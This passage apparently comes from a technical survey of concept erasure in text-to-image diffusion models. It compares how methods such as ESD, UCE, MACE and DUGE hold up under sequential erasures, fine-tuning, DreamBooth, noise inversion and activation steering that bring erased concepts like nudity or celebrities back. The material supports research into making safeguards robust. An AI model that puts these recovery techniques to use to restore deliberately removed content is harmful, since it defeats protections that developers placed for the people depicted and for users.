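The two-dimensional UCE example shows how a second erasure can interfere with the first. The first edit sent "car", at $(1,0)$, to zero and preserved the word at $(0,1)$. Now the developer erases "jeep", at $(0.6, 0.8)$, and lists only "jeep" and the preserved word. Starting from the edited matrix, the formula gives

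$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1.33 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Jeep" now goes to zero, but "car" has moved from zero to $(0, -1.33)$. The word "car" has an effect again, and nothing in the second request prevented that. A car wouldn't necessarily appear, because the new value points in a different direction from the original one. If the developer had listed "car" again, its value would have been only $(0, -0.24)$. In a full model, UCE's extra preservation terms would also limit the change.

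### Erased objects that came back

In *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) erased four sequences of five objects from Stable Diffusion 2. After each erasure, they generated 500 images per object and classified them with ResNet-50. They compared their own method, DUGE, with a naive method that fine-tunes the model to draw a randomly chosen object in place of the erased one. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier found the erased object just after its erasure, and the highest percentage after later erasures.

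| Object | Unedited model | Naive method | DUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 90.8 | 1.7 → 57.3 | 5.6 → 11.0 |
| Sunglasses | 54.5 | 8.8 → 73.9 | 8.3 → 4.1 |
| Computer mouse | 98.9 | 0.0 → 32.8 | 3.6 → 3.3 |
| Bow tie | 99.7 | 11.5 → 37.2 | 14.7 → 10.9 |
| Golf ball | 95.8 | 0.9 → 3.6 | 9.8 → 9.4 |
| Garbage truck | 86.7 | 1.3 → 1.4 | 1.7 → 10.4 |

The replacement pictures may explain the parachute's return. To erase oranges, the naive method trained the model to draw umbrellas instead, and an umbrella's canopy looks much like a parachute's. The sunglasses' return is harder to explain. They came back after the model learned to draw oranges in place of brooms, then fell to 14.9% after the next request. A test at the end of the sequence would have missed most of that return.

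These figures show that a later request can restore an erased object, but they don't measure how often this happens with ESD or MACE, because the naive method isn't a published erasure method. DUGE mostly prevented erased objects from returning. It trains the attention maps for the erased word towards a reversed target, much as ESD does with noise predictions. It also rehearses a small set of captions that mention none of the erased objects, and limits how far the weights move from the previous version.

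The rehearsal and the limit matter a great deal for preserving other concepts. In the sequence that erased umbrellas last, the model using DUGE still drew them in 85.6% of images just before their erasure, compared with 29.1% for the naive method. When Thakral and colleagues removed both safeguards, after four requests the score was zero for all five objects, even for umbrellas, which were not due to be erased until the fifth.

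### When the rest of the model collapses

In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) erased longer sequences of 12 styles or 12 objects from a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to draw 60 styles and 20 objects reliably. With concept ablation, the earlier erasures mostly held, but the model quickly lost unrelated concepts and couldn't produce meaningful images by the end. SculpMem, a newer method designed for erasing many concepts, did better at first but also collapsed. ESD on SDXL collapsed too, in a shorter sequence of celebrities.

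High erasure scores in these tests are weak evidence that an erasure lasts, because an unrecognisable picture also counts as a success.

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, found the same pattern with more methods. They erased ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, apples and Van Gogh's style, and averaged the results over five random orders. They used a model that answers questions about images to judge the pictures. The table gives success rates in per cent after one, five and ten requests. LACU is the paper's own method, and gradient projection comes from Lee and colleagues.

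| Method | Concept erased | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 99 → 93 → 96 | 55 → 29 → 9 | 77 → 28 → 8 |
| UCE | 99 → 86 → 96 | 65 → 30 → 8 | 39 → 26 → 5 |
| MACE | 99 → 94 → 97 | 69 → 6 → 3 | 83 → 3 → 2 |
| DUGE | 96 → 69 → 74 | 70 → 73 → 62 | 85 → 80 → 73 |
| Gradient projection | 99 → 86 → 83 | 68 → 69 → 61 | 85 → 78 → 71 |
| LACU | 99 → 89 → 90 | 84 → 80 → 72 | 89 → 87 → 87 |

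MACE had erased 100 celebrities at once while keeping most other faces recognisable, but here ten erasures one after another left almost nothing. Although the two tests used different concepts, they suggest that success with a long list doesn't carry over to a series of separate requests.

DUGE's erasure score fell from 96% to 69% after five requests, which could mean that earlier concepts had returned or that the method erased later concepts less well. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the score covers every concept erased so far or only the latest one, so we can't tell from this table how much came back.

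### Why repeated erasure does so much damage

Lee and colleagues blame the distance that the weights travel from the original model. If $L$ is the model's loss on the concepts it should keep, a Taylor expansion around $\theta_0$ gives approximately

$$|L(\theta) - L(\theta_0)| \le \lVert \nabla L(\theta_0) \rVert\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H \rVert\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

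where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Small changes to the weights therefore can't do much damage, while large ones might. This is an upper limit, and it leaves out higher-order terms, so it doesn't prove that distance causes the collapse.

However, the measurements fit the explanation. When concept ablation erased concepts one at a time, the weights moved steadily further from those of the original model. When it instead restarted from the original model and erased the whole list together, they moved hardly any further as the list grew. Longer training doesn't account for the difference, because both approaches had used 2,100 training steps after six concepts, and the sequential one had still moved the weights much further.

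Starting again from the original weights for each new request would therefore avoid much of the damage, and the developer would erase every earlier concept again along with the new one. But the total work grows faster than the number of requests, and the developer must keep the original model.

Gradient projection is a cheaper remedy. A language model proposes concepts close to the one being erased, and their text vectors become the columns of a matrix $C$. The method then removes the part of each update $g$ that would affect them:

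$$g' = \left(I - C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top\right) g$$

Any vector $c$ in the span of $C$ satisfies $g'^\top c = 0$, so a small update leaves the keys and values of those neighbours unchanged. Lee and colleagues use this to protect concepts the model should keep. In principle, a developer could protect earlier erasures in the same way by adding the names of the erased concepts to $C$.

LACU is designed to limit how much each erasure changes the model. For every prompt containing the unwanted concept, a language model generates ten replacements that keep the rest of the scene. LACU picks the replacement whose noise predictions are closest to those for the original prompt. It also rehearses the ten nearest concepts that should be preserved and penalises large changes to the weights.

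The choice of replacement also carries a risk, because the new prompt may still describe the erased object. In the paper's example, "a sliced apple on a wooden cutting board" becomes "a sliced red fruit" on the same board. A model could easily draw an apple for the new prompt, even though it doesn't name one. George and colleagues still measured 90% erasure after ten requests, so this can't have happened most of the time.

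### The return of individual training images

Sometimes a developer has to delete one training photograph rather than a concept. Removing a picture of a dog, for example, shouldn't stop the model from drawing dogs. If the model later reproduces that photograph, this is a different failure from the return of an erased concept, and the rates of the two failures aren't comparable.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted 300 celebrity photographs one after another from a small face generator trained on CelebA-HQ. They added noise to each deleted photograph, had the model rebuild it and used a copy detector to score how similar the result was to the original. They counted a photograph as having reappeared if its score was below 0.7 just after deletion and 0.7 or higher at the end. They also deleted 30 memorised images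 from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested those with text prompts. The table gives the percentage of successful deletions that had failed by the end.

| Method | Faces, 50 deletions | Faces, 300 deletions | Stable Diffusion, 30 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.0 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| EraseDiff | 12.3 | 53.9 | 31.3 |
| ReTrack | 2.2 | 49.8 | 6.9 |
| LASTING | 0.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 |

SISS and ReTrack were designed to delete individual images. LASTING is the paper's own method and builds on SISS.

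The face test gives the model a strong hint, because the noisy input still contains part of the deleted photograph. When the test was repeated with more noise, EraseDiff's rate after 300 deletions fell from 59.8% to 17.1%. The Stable Diffusion results are better evidence about ordinary use because the model receives only a caption, although the test used only captions whose pictures the original model had memorised.

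A stronger deletion didn't last longer. When Kim, Lee and colleagues trained SISS for more steps on each photograph, similarity just after deletion fell from 0.28 to 0.07. But 31.0% of the photographs had returned after 300 deletions, compared with 9.7% after normal training.

The photographs that returned tended to have close variants that the model could still denoise well. LASTING searches for such a variant, changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255, and deletes the variant instead of the exact photograph. This takes about 16 minutes per face, compared with 4 minutes for SISS. On Stable Diffusion, LASTING's benefit over ReTrack is doubtful, because 93.3% of ReTrack's deletions were still effective at the end, compared with 88.3% of LASTING's.

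Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*, also saw similarity to the first deleted photograph rise again during sequences of 50 deletions. Their remedy records how each deletion changes the model's predictions on a few noisy copies of the photograph. If $y$ is the prediction just after deletion, $d$ the change that the deletion caused and $\Phi(\theta)$ the current prediction, then

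$$m = \left\langle \Phi(\theta) - y,\; \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert} \right\rangle$$

is negative when the model has moved back towards its old behaviour. Later training adds a penalty of $m^2$ in that case and none otherwise. On CelebA-HQ, final similarity was 0.397, compared with 0.411 for ReTrack, but both varied by about 0.07 between runs. Image quality improved more clearly on average.

### Merging models and stacking LoRAs

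Merging an erased model with one that never had the erasure directly weakens the erasure. Lee and colleagues tested a simple case, blending erased models with their original in different proportions. For many concepts, the pictures hardly changed over most of the range as the erased model's share increased, and a classifier still recognised the concept nearly 100% of the time. Past a threshold that differed between concepts, recognition suddenly fell to zero. Someone who blends an erased model equally with an unerased one may therefore unintentionally restore the concept almost in full. Lee and colleagues didn't test merging two models fine-tuned for different purposes, which is what hobbyists usually do.

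Developers can also merge erasures deliberately. Lee and colleagues erased each concept from a separate copy of the original model, kept only the largest weight changes in each copy and averaged them. This preserved other concepts better than the other remedies that don't take related concepts into account.

Some erasures survive even though a plain average of 12 copies keeps only a twelfth of each change. They also found that erasures using the same anchor make very similar weight changes, which may explain the survival, since similar changes reinforce one another in the average. With different anchors, a merge could more easily push a concept back below its threshold.

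None of the studies in this section measured whether adding a community LoRA to an erased image generator, quantising it or distilling it brings a concept back. Unlike a merge, a LoRA leaves the erasure's weight change at full strength, but it can still counteract the erasure, as the LoRA trained on sneakers in *Safety Alignment Backfires* apparently learned to do. Several add-ons together could have effects that testing each one alone would not reveal. If the erasure is itself a separate LoRA, a user who turns down its strength to make room for another style also weakens the erasure.

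### Quantisation and distillation

Quantisation could undo an erasure that makes many tiny changes. Suppose a 4-bit format allows 16 values spaced 0.1 apart, and an erasure changes one weight from 0.432 to 0.434. Both values round to 0.4, so the edit to that weight disappears.

If an erasure shifts each weight in a model by 0.002 and compression rounds the weights to values 0.1 apart, about one in 50 weights will cross a rounding boundary, assuming they are spread evenly between those values. Each of those weights changes by 0.1 after rounding, and the rest don't change. The average shift is still about 0.002, but rounding adds a lot of noise. Whether the concept returns depends on how the model responds to that noise, so a developer would have to run the erasure test again on the compressed version.

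Whether distillation undoes an erasure depends on the new model's starting weights and training prompts. If the model starts from the original, unerased weights and the prompts never mention cars, little in its training will stop it from drawing them. If the prompts mention cars, it can learn to respond as the erased model does. Starting from the erased weights is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, with the erased model's outputs as the training target.

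## Is the erased concept still stored in the model?

After UCE or ESD erases an object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, much of the model's ability to draw it probably remains. The best evidence comes from tests that bring the object back without showing the model a picture of it. Training on pictures of the object also restores it, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have relearned it.

What a generator learns about a concept such as churches is spread across its weights, so "stored" needs a definition. The natural comparison is between the erased model and one trained from scratch on data without churches. If the erased model can return to drawing churches more easily than the other model can learn to draw them, its weights still contain some of what the original model learned.

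### Avoiding a concept or making it unlikely

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways in which an erasure could work. Bayes' rule shows the difference. The probability that a model produces image $x$ for prompt $c$ is

$$P_\theta(x \mid c) \propto P_\theta(x)\,P_\theta(c \mid x)$$

Here $P_\theta(x)$ is the probability of the image without any prompt, and $P_\theta(c \mid x)$ measures how strongly the model connects the image with the prompt. If either one is lowered for images of churches, the model will rarely generate a church when someone asks for one.

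Guidance-based avoidance interferes with $P_\theta(c \mid x)$. The word "church" then produces a different picture, but the model can still draw a church if something other than the word leads it there. Destruction-based removal lowers $P_\theta(x)$ for pictures of churches in general. The prompt still pushes the model towards a church, but the model produces something similar instead, such as another kind of building.

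If an erasure works by avoidance, an erased concept such as churches should return when a tester finds a new text vector for it, supplies part of a picture or disturbs the denoising. Pictures made from the erased name should also vary a lot, because the name no longer guides the model toward a particular kind of image. If the erasure works by removal, those tests should fail to bring the concept back, and the replacement should be much the same each time. Related concepts should also be damaged more, since the training makes a whole region of images less likely.

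A method's formula isn't enough to determine which account applies. ESD's derivation starts from lowering the probability of the images themselves, which suggests removal, but its training only corrects the model's prediction for the named phrase. Nothing in that training directly makes a church less likely when the prompt is empty.

### Which methods fell on which side

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three of the methods work as follows:

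- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the concept less likely.
- The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then subtracts that change from the original weights.
- STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

The table gives the preprint's results as the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The embeddings came from textual inversion on the erased model. For the next column, the unedited model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the image. In the noise test, the researchers added random noise after each step, ran the model several times and kept the image that best matched the concept. The last column shows how often the model correctly drew unrelated concepts.

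| Method | Concept named | Learned embedding | Picture begun by original | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
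| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u behave like avoidance. They suppress the concept when the prompt names it, but it returns in all the other tests. Gradient ascent behaves most like removal. It also damaged unrelated concepts the most, but the model still drew more than half of them correctly, so general damage can't explain the whole result.

The remaining methods are harder to classify because their results varied by test. RECE resisted an attack with optimised prompts, which restored the concept in only 7.2% of images, but it did badly against attacks that used embeddings or half-finished pictures. The task-vector model resisted embeddings but could fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. STEREO did well except when the original model drew the first ten steps.

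Inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing region of a picture, gave less informative results. The classifier processed the whole picture, including the part the researchers had left visible, so every method scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also tracked how the replacement pictures changed as the erasure grew stronger. Gradient ascent and the task vector tended to settle on one alternative, while both versions of ESD gave more varied pictures, as the two accounts predict. This is weaker evidence than the other tests provide, because a method can produce a consistent replacement without removing anything. UCE, for example, can do this by redirecting a name to a chosen anchor.

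The noise test is the best evidence on whether the concept is still stored, because it gives the model no picture of the concept and no new text vector. Keeping the best of several images inflates the rate, but it can't make a model draw something it is unable to draw. The preprint also sketches a proof that added noise gives the erased concept a probability above zero. That proof relies on the assumption that the model retains a weak signal of the concept, so the evidence for storage comes from the experiment.

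A benign user could produce some of the effect by choosing another sampler from a menu. With the usual deterministic sampler, the erased concepts almost never appeared. With DDPM, a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, they appeared in 13.0% of images after erasure with ESD-u, 16.9% with UCE and 20.4% with ESD-x. If these figures are also the best of several attempts, a single image would show the concept less often.

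The final version of the study adds a test in which a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in noisy latents, steers the denoising towards it. Lu and colleagues report that this reveals traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other tests, and they conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. But the classifier adds its own information about the concept, so this test is less direct evidence of storage than a test using plain noise.

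### Teaching an erased model with DreamBooth

Liu and Zhang used ordinary DreamBooth personalisation to train erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures of the erased object. The owner in the earlier example would do the same to get pictures of her dog. After 500 training steps, they measured how often ResNet-50 recognised the object. The arrows in the table show the change from the erased model to the personalised one, in per cent.

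| Object | Original model | ESD, then DreamBooth | UCE, then DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.75 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 9 |
| Chain saw | 77.25 | 0 → 54.25 | 0 → 98.5 |
| Church | 77 | 4.75 → 40.5 | 25 → 78.5 |
| English springer | 89.25 | 0 → 82.25 | 1.5 → 75.5 |
| French horn | 99.75 | 0 → 76.5 | 2.5 → 81 |
| Garbage truck | 78.75 | 0 → 41 | 11 → 88 |
| Gas pump | 65.75 | 0 → 36.75 | 3 → 27.5 |
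| Golf ball | 93.25 | 0 → 33.75 | 68.5 → 15 |
| Parachute | 93 | 0 → 80 | 0.85 → 80 |
| Tench | 68 | 0 → 19.75 | 0 → 29.5 |
| **Average** | **74.88** | **0.48 → 46.98** | **11.24 → 58.25** |

For the cassette player, training took about four minutes on one graphics card. A second method, which deliberately reverses an erasure, raised the average after ESD to 76.68%. Liu and Zhang conclude that both erasures suppress a concept without removing it.

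The DreamBooth results don't establish that the erased concept is still stored in the model. After erasure with UCE, personalisation raised the score for chain saws to 98.5%, above the original model's 77.25%. Restoring the original model's ability can't account for the excess, so the new pictures or the training procedure must have contributed.

Conversely, a low score after DreamBooth isn't evidence that the model couldn't draw the concept beforehand. UCE had barely erased the golf ball. ResNet-50 still recognised it in 68.5% of images before DreamBooth, but in only 15% afterwards.

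The results for artists' styles are even harder to interpret. After ESD and DreamBooth, the CLIP score for Caravaggio was 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. Liu and Zhang take such scores as a sign that the styles remained latent. But recovered knowledge alone can't explain a score four times the original's, and CLIP scores between a text and an image are seldom close to 1, so the measurement may be flawed.

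### The missing control

A model that never knew the concept would show how much the pictures teach by themselves. Let $r_E(n)$ be the recognition rate for the erased model after $n$ training steps, and $r_N(n)$ the rate for a model that never saw the concept, trained on the same pictures in the same way. Liu and Zhang report the rise

$$r_E(n) - r_E(0)$$

The evidence for storage would be the difference

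$$r_E(n) - r_N(n)$$

For UCE, the average rise is 47 percentage points. If a model that had never seen these objects also reached 58% after 500 steps, that rise would not show whether the concept was still stored. If it reached only 10%, most of the recovery would depend on something the erasure had left behind.

Retraining Stable Diffusion without chain saws would be very expensive, but the experiment doesn't need a model of that size. A researcher could train one small generator on a full dataset and another on the same data with one object left out, erase that object from the first, and then train both on the same few pictures of it. Testing after every few steps would show which model learns the object faster. Prompting both for versions of the object that the pictures don't show would also help. If all the pictures show red parachutes and only the erased model also draws striped ones,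 it probably kept something from its first training.

Neither Liu and Zhang nor the other fine-tuning studies described so far report this comparison. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an unedited model on the same drawings as the erased models, but that control shows how the drawings affect a model that can already generate the concept, so it can't substitute for the missing comparison.

When an erased concept returns after training on unrelated images, those images are unlikely to have retaught it. For example, after ESD erased cars from a model, the model began generating cars again when it was trained on pictures of trout, bees and roses.

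### Finding noise that leads back to a picture

Weng and colleagues showed that an erased model often redraws an object if an editing program first works backwards from a picture of it to a suitable starting noise. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) asked whether such noise is a plausible starting point. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, though not every combination. After erasure with any of the nine methods, models could still closely reproduce pictures of the erased concept. The copies were less exact for churches and Van Gogh's paintings, which contain more fine detail.

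Stable Diffusion draws its starting noise from a normal distribution. The negative log-likelihood of a noise vector $z$ with $D$ numbers is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 + \tfrac{D}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

so it depends only on the vector's length. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how far these values were from those of genuine random noise, for pictures of the erased concept and for ordinary COCO photographs. They then divided the first distance by the second. A ratio near 1 means that the erased pictures are about as reachable as ordinary ones, and a high ratio means that the erasure has pushed them away. The highest was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many were close to the unedited model's.

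Although the erased concept is reachable, this result doesn't mean that a user could stumble on the noise that produces it by trying new seeds. In one example, nudity after EraseDiff, the averages for the two sets of pictures were about 24,400 and 24,900. Random noise averaged 23,300 with a standard deviation of 91, so both averages were more than ten standard deviations above it. The pictures in each set varied much more widely than random noise does, though, so a few of them probably fell within its normal range.

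Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to the missing control in *TINA+*, although they tested inversion rather than fine-tuning. They inverted pictures using a network with random weights. The network had learned nothing, but it still reproduced recognisable versions of the pictures.

As an extreme example, suppose a network always predicted zero noise. Inversion would only multiply the picture's latent $z_0$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, where $T$ is the last step, and generation would divide it by the same factor, returning the original picture. The shrunken latent would have a squared length of $\bar\alpha_T\lVert z_0 \rVert^2$, far below the value of about $D$ expected for random noise.

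TINA+ therefore calculates the expected squared length at every step,

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

and penalises a latent that falls far below it. Xiang and colleagues report that this suppresses false reconstructions while still recovering concepts that twelve different methods had erased. The ratio in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* might miss the same fault. In a random network, the latents of erased and ordinary pictures could both shrink, which would leave the ratio near 1.

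A random network is also a weak control because it has learned nothing about images. A model trained on everything except churches would have learned about walls, windows and sky, and might rebuild a picture of a church from those. Passing the TINA+ check suggests that the erased model has useful knowledge of images, but not necessarily of churches.

### Adding back what an erasure weakened

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, changed the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while making an image. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For a cat, the test works as follows:

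1. Give the original and the erased model pairs of prompts that describe the same scene, one with a cat and one with a dog.
2. Find 30 features that respond strongly to "cat" in the original model but much less after the erasure.
3. Measure how much "cat" changed each feature in the original model, on average.
4. Add those amounts to the erased model's activations at every denoising step, and test prompts for cats in scenes that weren't used to choose the features.

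The last step changes neither the weights nor the prompts. As a control, the researchers added the same amounts to random features. They counted a concept as recovered if the share of images showing it was at least 20 percentage points higher than in the control and a statistical test also favoured the chosen features over the random ones.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method met this standard. They included 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content. The researchers call the total exploratory because it counts the better result from two ways of choosing layers, and because they reused some test scenes after seeing earlier results.

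In a fresh test on cats erased with UCE, the chosen features restored the cat in 7 of 48 images (about 15%), and random features restored it in none. That rate is below the study's own threshold and far below the 76% in the exploratory test. Human raters saw a stronger effect in another sample from the same model, finding a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. In a small test on FLUX.1 [schnell] with English springers erased, the chosen features restored the dog in 11 of 48 images and random features in 8, which is too close to show a clear effect.

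The detector sometimes counted a concept as present on slight evidence, such as cat fur without a cat. But the choice of features still mattered. With one way of choosing layers, the concept appeared in 40% of images on average when the researchers used its own features, and in 4% with another concept's features.

These results show that an erased model can often still turn the original model's internal signal for "cat" into an image of a cat. The added signal could even produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it. But because the test supplies the signal from outside, it doesn't show how much of it the erased model kept, and Shi and colleagues leave that question open. A separately trained model that had never seen cats wouldn't be a simple control, because its layers would represent images differently and the original's signal might not represent cats there.

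Work on classifiers, which assign labels instead of generating images, offers a close parallel. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), not to be confused with the similarly titled study by George and colleagues, finds that many unlearning methods mainly break the link between a network's internal features and its final layer. A simple linear classifier trained on those features can recover nearly the original accuracy. But features learned from other classes can sometimes distinguish a class the network never saw, so this result also needs a comparison with a network trained without that class.

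## Why does unrelated training undo an erasure?

No one has established why unrelated training undoes an erasure. The most plausible explanation is that an erasure is a small, recent change to weights that many concepts share, and later training does nothing to preserve it. Suriyakumar and colleagues claim to prove that some resurgence is inevitable, but the proof in their preprint doesn't support that conclusion.

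### Later training doesn't protect the erasure

When someone fine-tunes a model on pictures of roses, the training reduces the noise-prediction error on those pictures. The loss has no term for cars, so a model that starts drawing erased cars again pays no penalty. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss on the new pictures and $R(\theta)$ a smooth measure of how readily the model draws the erased concept. One small training step of size $\eta$ changes $R$ by about

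$$-\eta\,\nabla R(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

Roses and cars use many of the same weights, so this product will rarely be exactly zero, but it could be positive or negative. Shared weights therefore explain why fine-tuning changes an erasure, but not why the erasure so often weakens. Something must also push the model back towards its old behaviour.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that unrelated training can restore erased content because erasure moves the weights only a short way from the original model, and even modest fine-tuning tends to move them back. The blog post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* gives a similar explanation for language models. Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, so the structure behind a capability survives, and later training can reconnect that structure more easily than it can build something new.

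An early version of Suriyakumar and colleagues' preprint, which tested only MACE, has some evidence for this. MACE's closed-form step includes a preservation term, weighted by $\lambda_1$, that keeps the new matrices close to the old ones. The researchers tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0 to 1 on a model with ten celebrities erased. Resurgence was greater at larger values, and above 0.001 the detector recognised the erased person in more than half of the images. For ships, $\lambda_1$ made no difference to resurgence.

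The celebrity result fits the idea that a larger change lasts longer. But a high $\lambda_1$ can also weaken the erasure from the start, so a high rate after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show how much came back.

Better evidence comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers unlearn particular training images, which reduced accuracy on those images to around 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on the remaining training images only. Accuracy on the deleted images rose to nearly 100%, but it stayed at 50% in a classifier trained from scratch without those images. The remaining images alone therefore can't explain the recovery, which must have relied on something the unlearning had left behind.

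Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the distance between a classifier's original and unlearned weights helped predict how well it resisted recovery. This may not hold for image generators, because recognising one deleted photograph is a different task from drawing a whole concept.

The number of weights an erasure changes is a poor guide to how long the erasure lasts. UCE edits only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, yet its erasure of celebrities lasted longer than that of methods that change much more of the network. ESD-x trains fewer layers than ESD-u, but its erasure of golf balls also lasted longer. How far an erasure moves the weights may still matter, but which parts of the model it changes must matter too.

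### Repairing one concept can restore another

An erasure that damages neighbouring concepts gives later training something to repair, and the repair can bring back the erased concept. In the two-dimensional UCE example, erasing "car", at $(1,0)$, also changed the value for "jeep", at $(0.6, 0.8)$, to $(0, 0.8)$. Suppose a user now fine-tunes the model on pictures of jeeps, and that drawing them well requires the old value, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The error is $(0.6, 0)$. If training changes only the edited matrix $W$ and continues until the error is zero, gradient descent gives

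$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The value for "car" is now $(0.36, 0)$. It has recovered 36% of its original length, in its original direction, although no caption mentioned a car. If the user also trains on pictures for the preserved word at $(0,1)$, the only matrix that fits both words is the original one:

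| Words in the fine-tuning captions | Value for "car" afterwards |
|---|---|
| Preserved word only | (0, 0) |
| "Jeep" only | (0.36, 0) |
| "Jeep" and the preserved word | (1, 0) |

In the first row, nothing happens because the edit didn't damage the preserved word, so there is no error to correct. In the last row, the erased word comes back completely because the two other words span the plane. The example leaves out most of the real model, so it shows a possible mechanism but not how much of the measured resurgence that mechanism causes.

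The mechanism would help explain why ESD does so badly. ESD has no preservation term, so erasing one concept can also change others. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, ESD-u damaged other object classes much more than UCE did, so fine-tuning an ESD-u model on those objects would have more damage to repair.

However, Ren and colleagues found that erasing ten celebrities with UCE significantly reduced its scores on other celebrities. If repair were the whole explanation, training on other celebrities in Suriyakumar and colleagues' test should have brought back at least some of the erased ones, but it hardly did. The two tests may have used different anchors or preservation lists. Receler also badly damaged the styles of similar painters, but Van Gogh's style seldom returned after fine-tuning.

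### Are anchors a source of instability?

*The Illusion of Unlearning* offers a preliminary explanation for why mapping-based methods in particular are unstable. These methods redirect a concept to an anchor. For the golf ball, the study used the anchor "outdoor activity" with UCE, MACE and SPM. In this account, the redirection changes what the concept's name is linked to but leaves the visual part of the concept largely intact. If later training changes that link, the name can produce the old images again.

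The study's own results don't suggest that anchors are the main problem. The table shows how many concepts the model had been fine-tuned on when the erased content returned. Zero means the erasure had already failed before fine-tuning, and a dash means the study gives no result.

| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Pikachu | Van Gogh | Brad Pitt | Angelina Jolie | Lionel Messi | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
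| ESD | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| UCE | Never | Never | Never | 0 | Never | Never | Never | – |
| MACE | Never | 9 | Never | – | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Concept ablation | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | Never | 7 | – |
| SPM | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

ESD has no anchor, and every concept it erased came back. UCE, MACE, concept ablation and SPM all use anchors, but most of their failures in the table are zeros. When UCE or MACE did erase a concept, it usually stayed below the revival threshold. That threshold can miss a large partial return, as it did for nudity after MACE, but these results give no reason to think anchors make an erasure less stable.

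The choice of anchor matters more. In the early MACE experiments, Suriyakumar and colleagues redirected ten celebrities to "a person", to "an object", or to "a male celebrity" or "a female celebrity". The celebrity anchors led to the most resurgence, and "an object" almost eliminated it. For ships, "ground" worked better than "object".

How closely the anchor is related to the erased concept explains the celebrity and ship results better than how generic the anchor is. The researchers read the celebrity results as favouring generic anchors, but that doesn't fit the ship results, because "object" is more generic than "ground". "Object" is also more closely related to "ship", since a ship is a kind of object.

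Suriyakumar and colleagues used the choice of anchor as a proxy for how far the weights move. A simpler explanation is that an overlapping anchor leaves more of the concept in place. If "Jennifer Aniston" now produces a generic female celebrity, the picture already shares many features with her, and a small change could be enough to trigger the detector. Zhang and colleagues also found that overlapping anchors suppressed a concept least, even before any fine-tuning.

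### Why UCE's erasure of celebrities lasted

Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE is stable because it maps a celebrity's name directly to the anchor. The way a cross-attention matrix learns gives this conjecture some support.

Suppose the model trains on a caption containing a new name with text vector $c'$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that name's value. The gradient for the whole matrix is then $g\,c'^\top$. After one step of size $\eta$, the value for an erased name with vector $c$ becomes

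$$\big(W - \eta\, g\, c'^\top\big)c = Wc - \eta\,(c'^\top c)\,g$$

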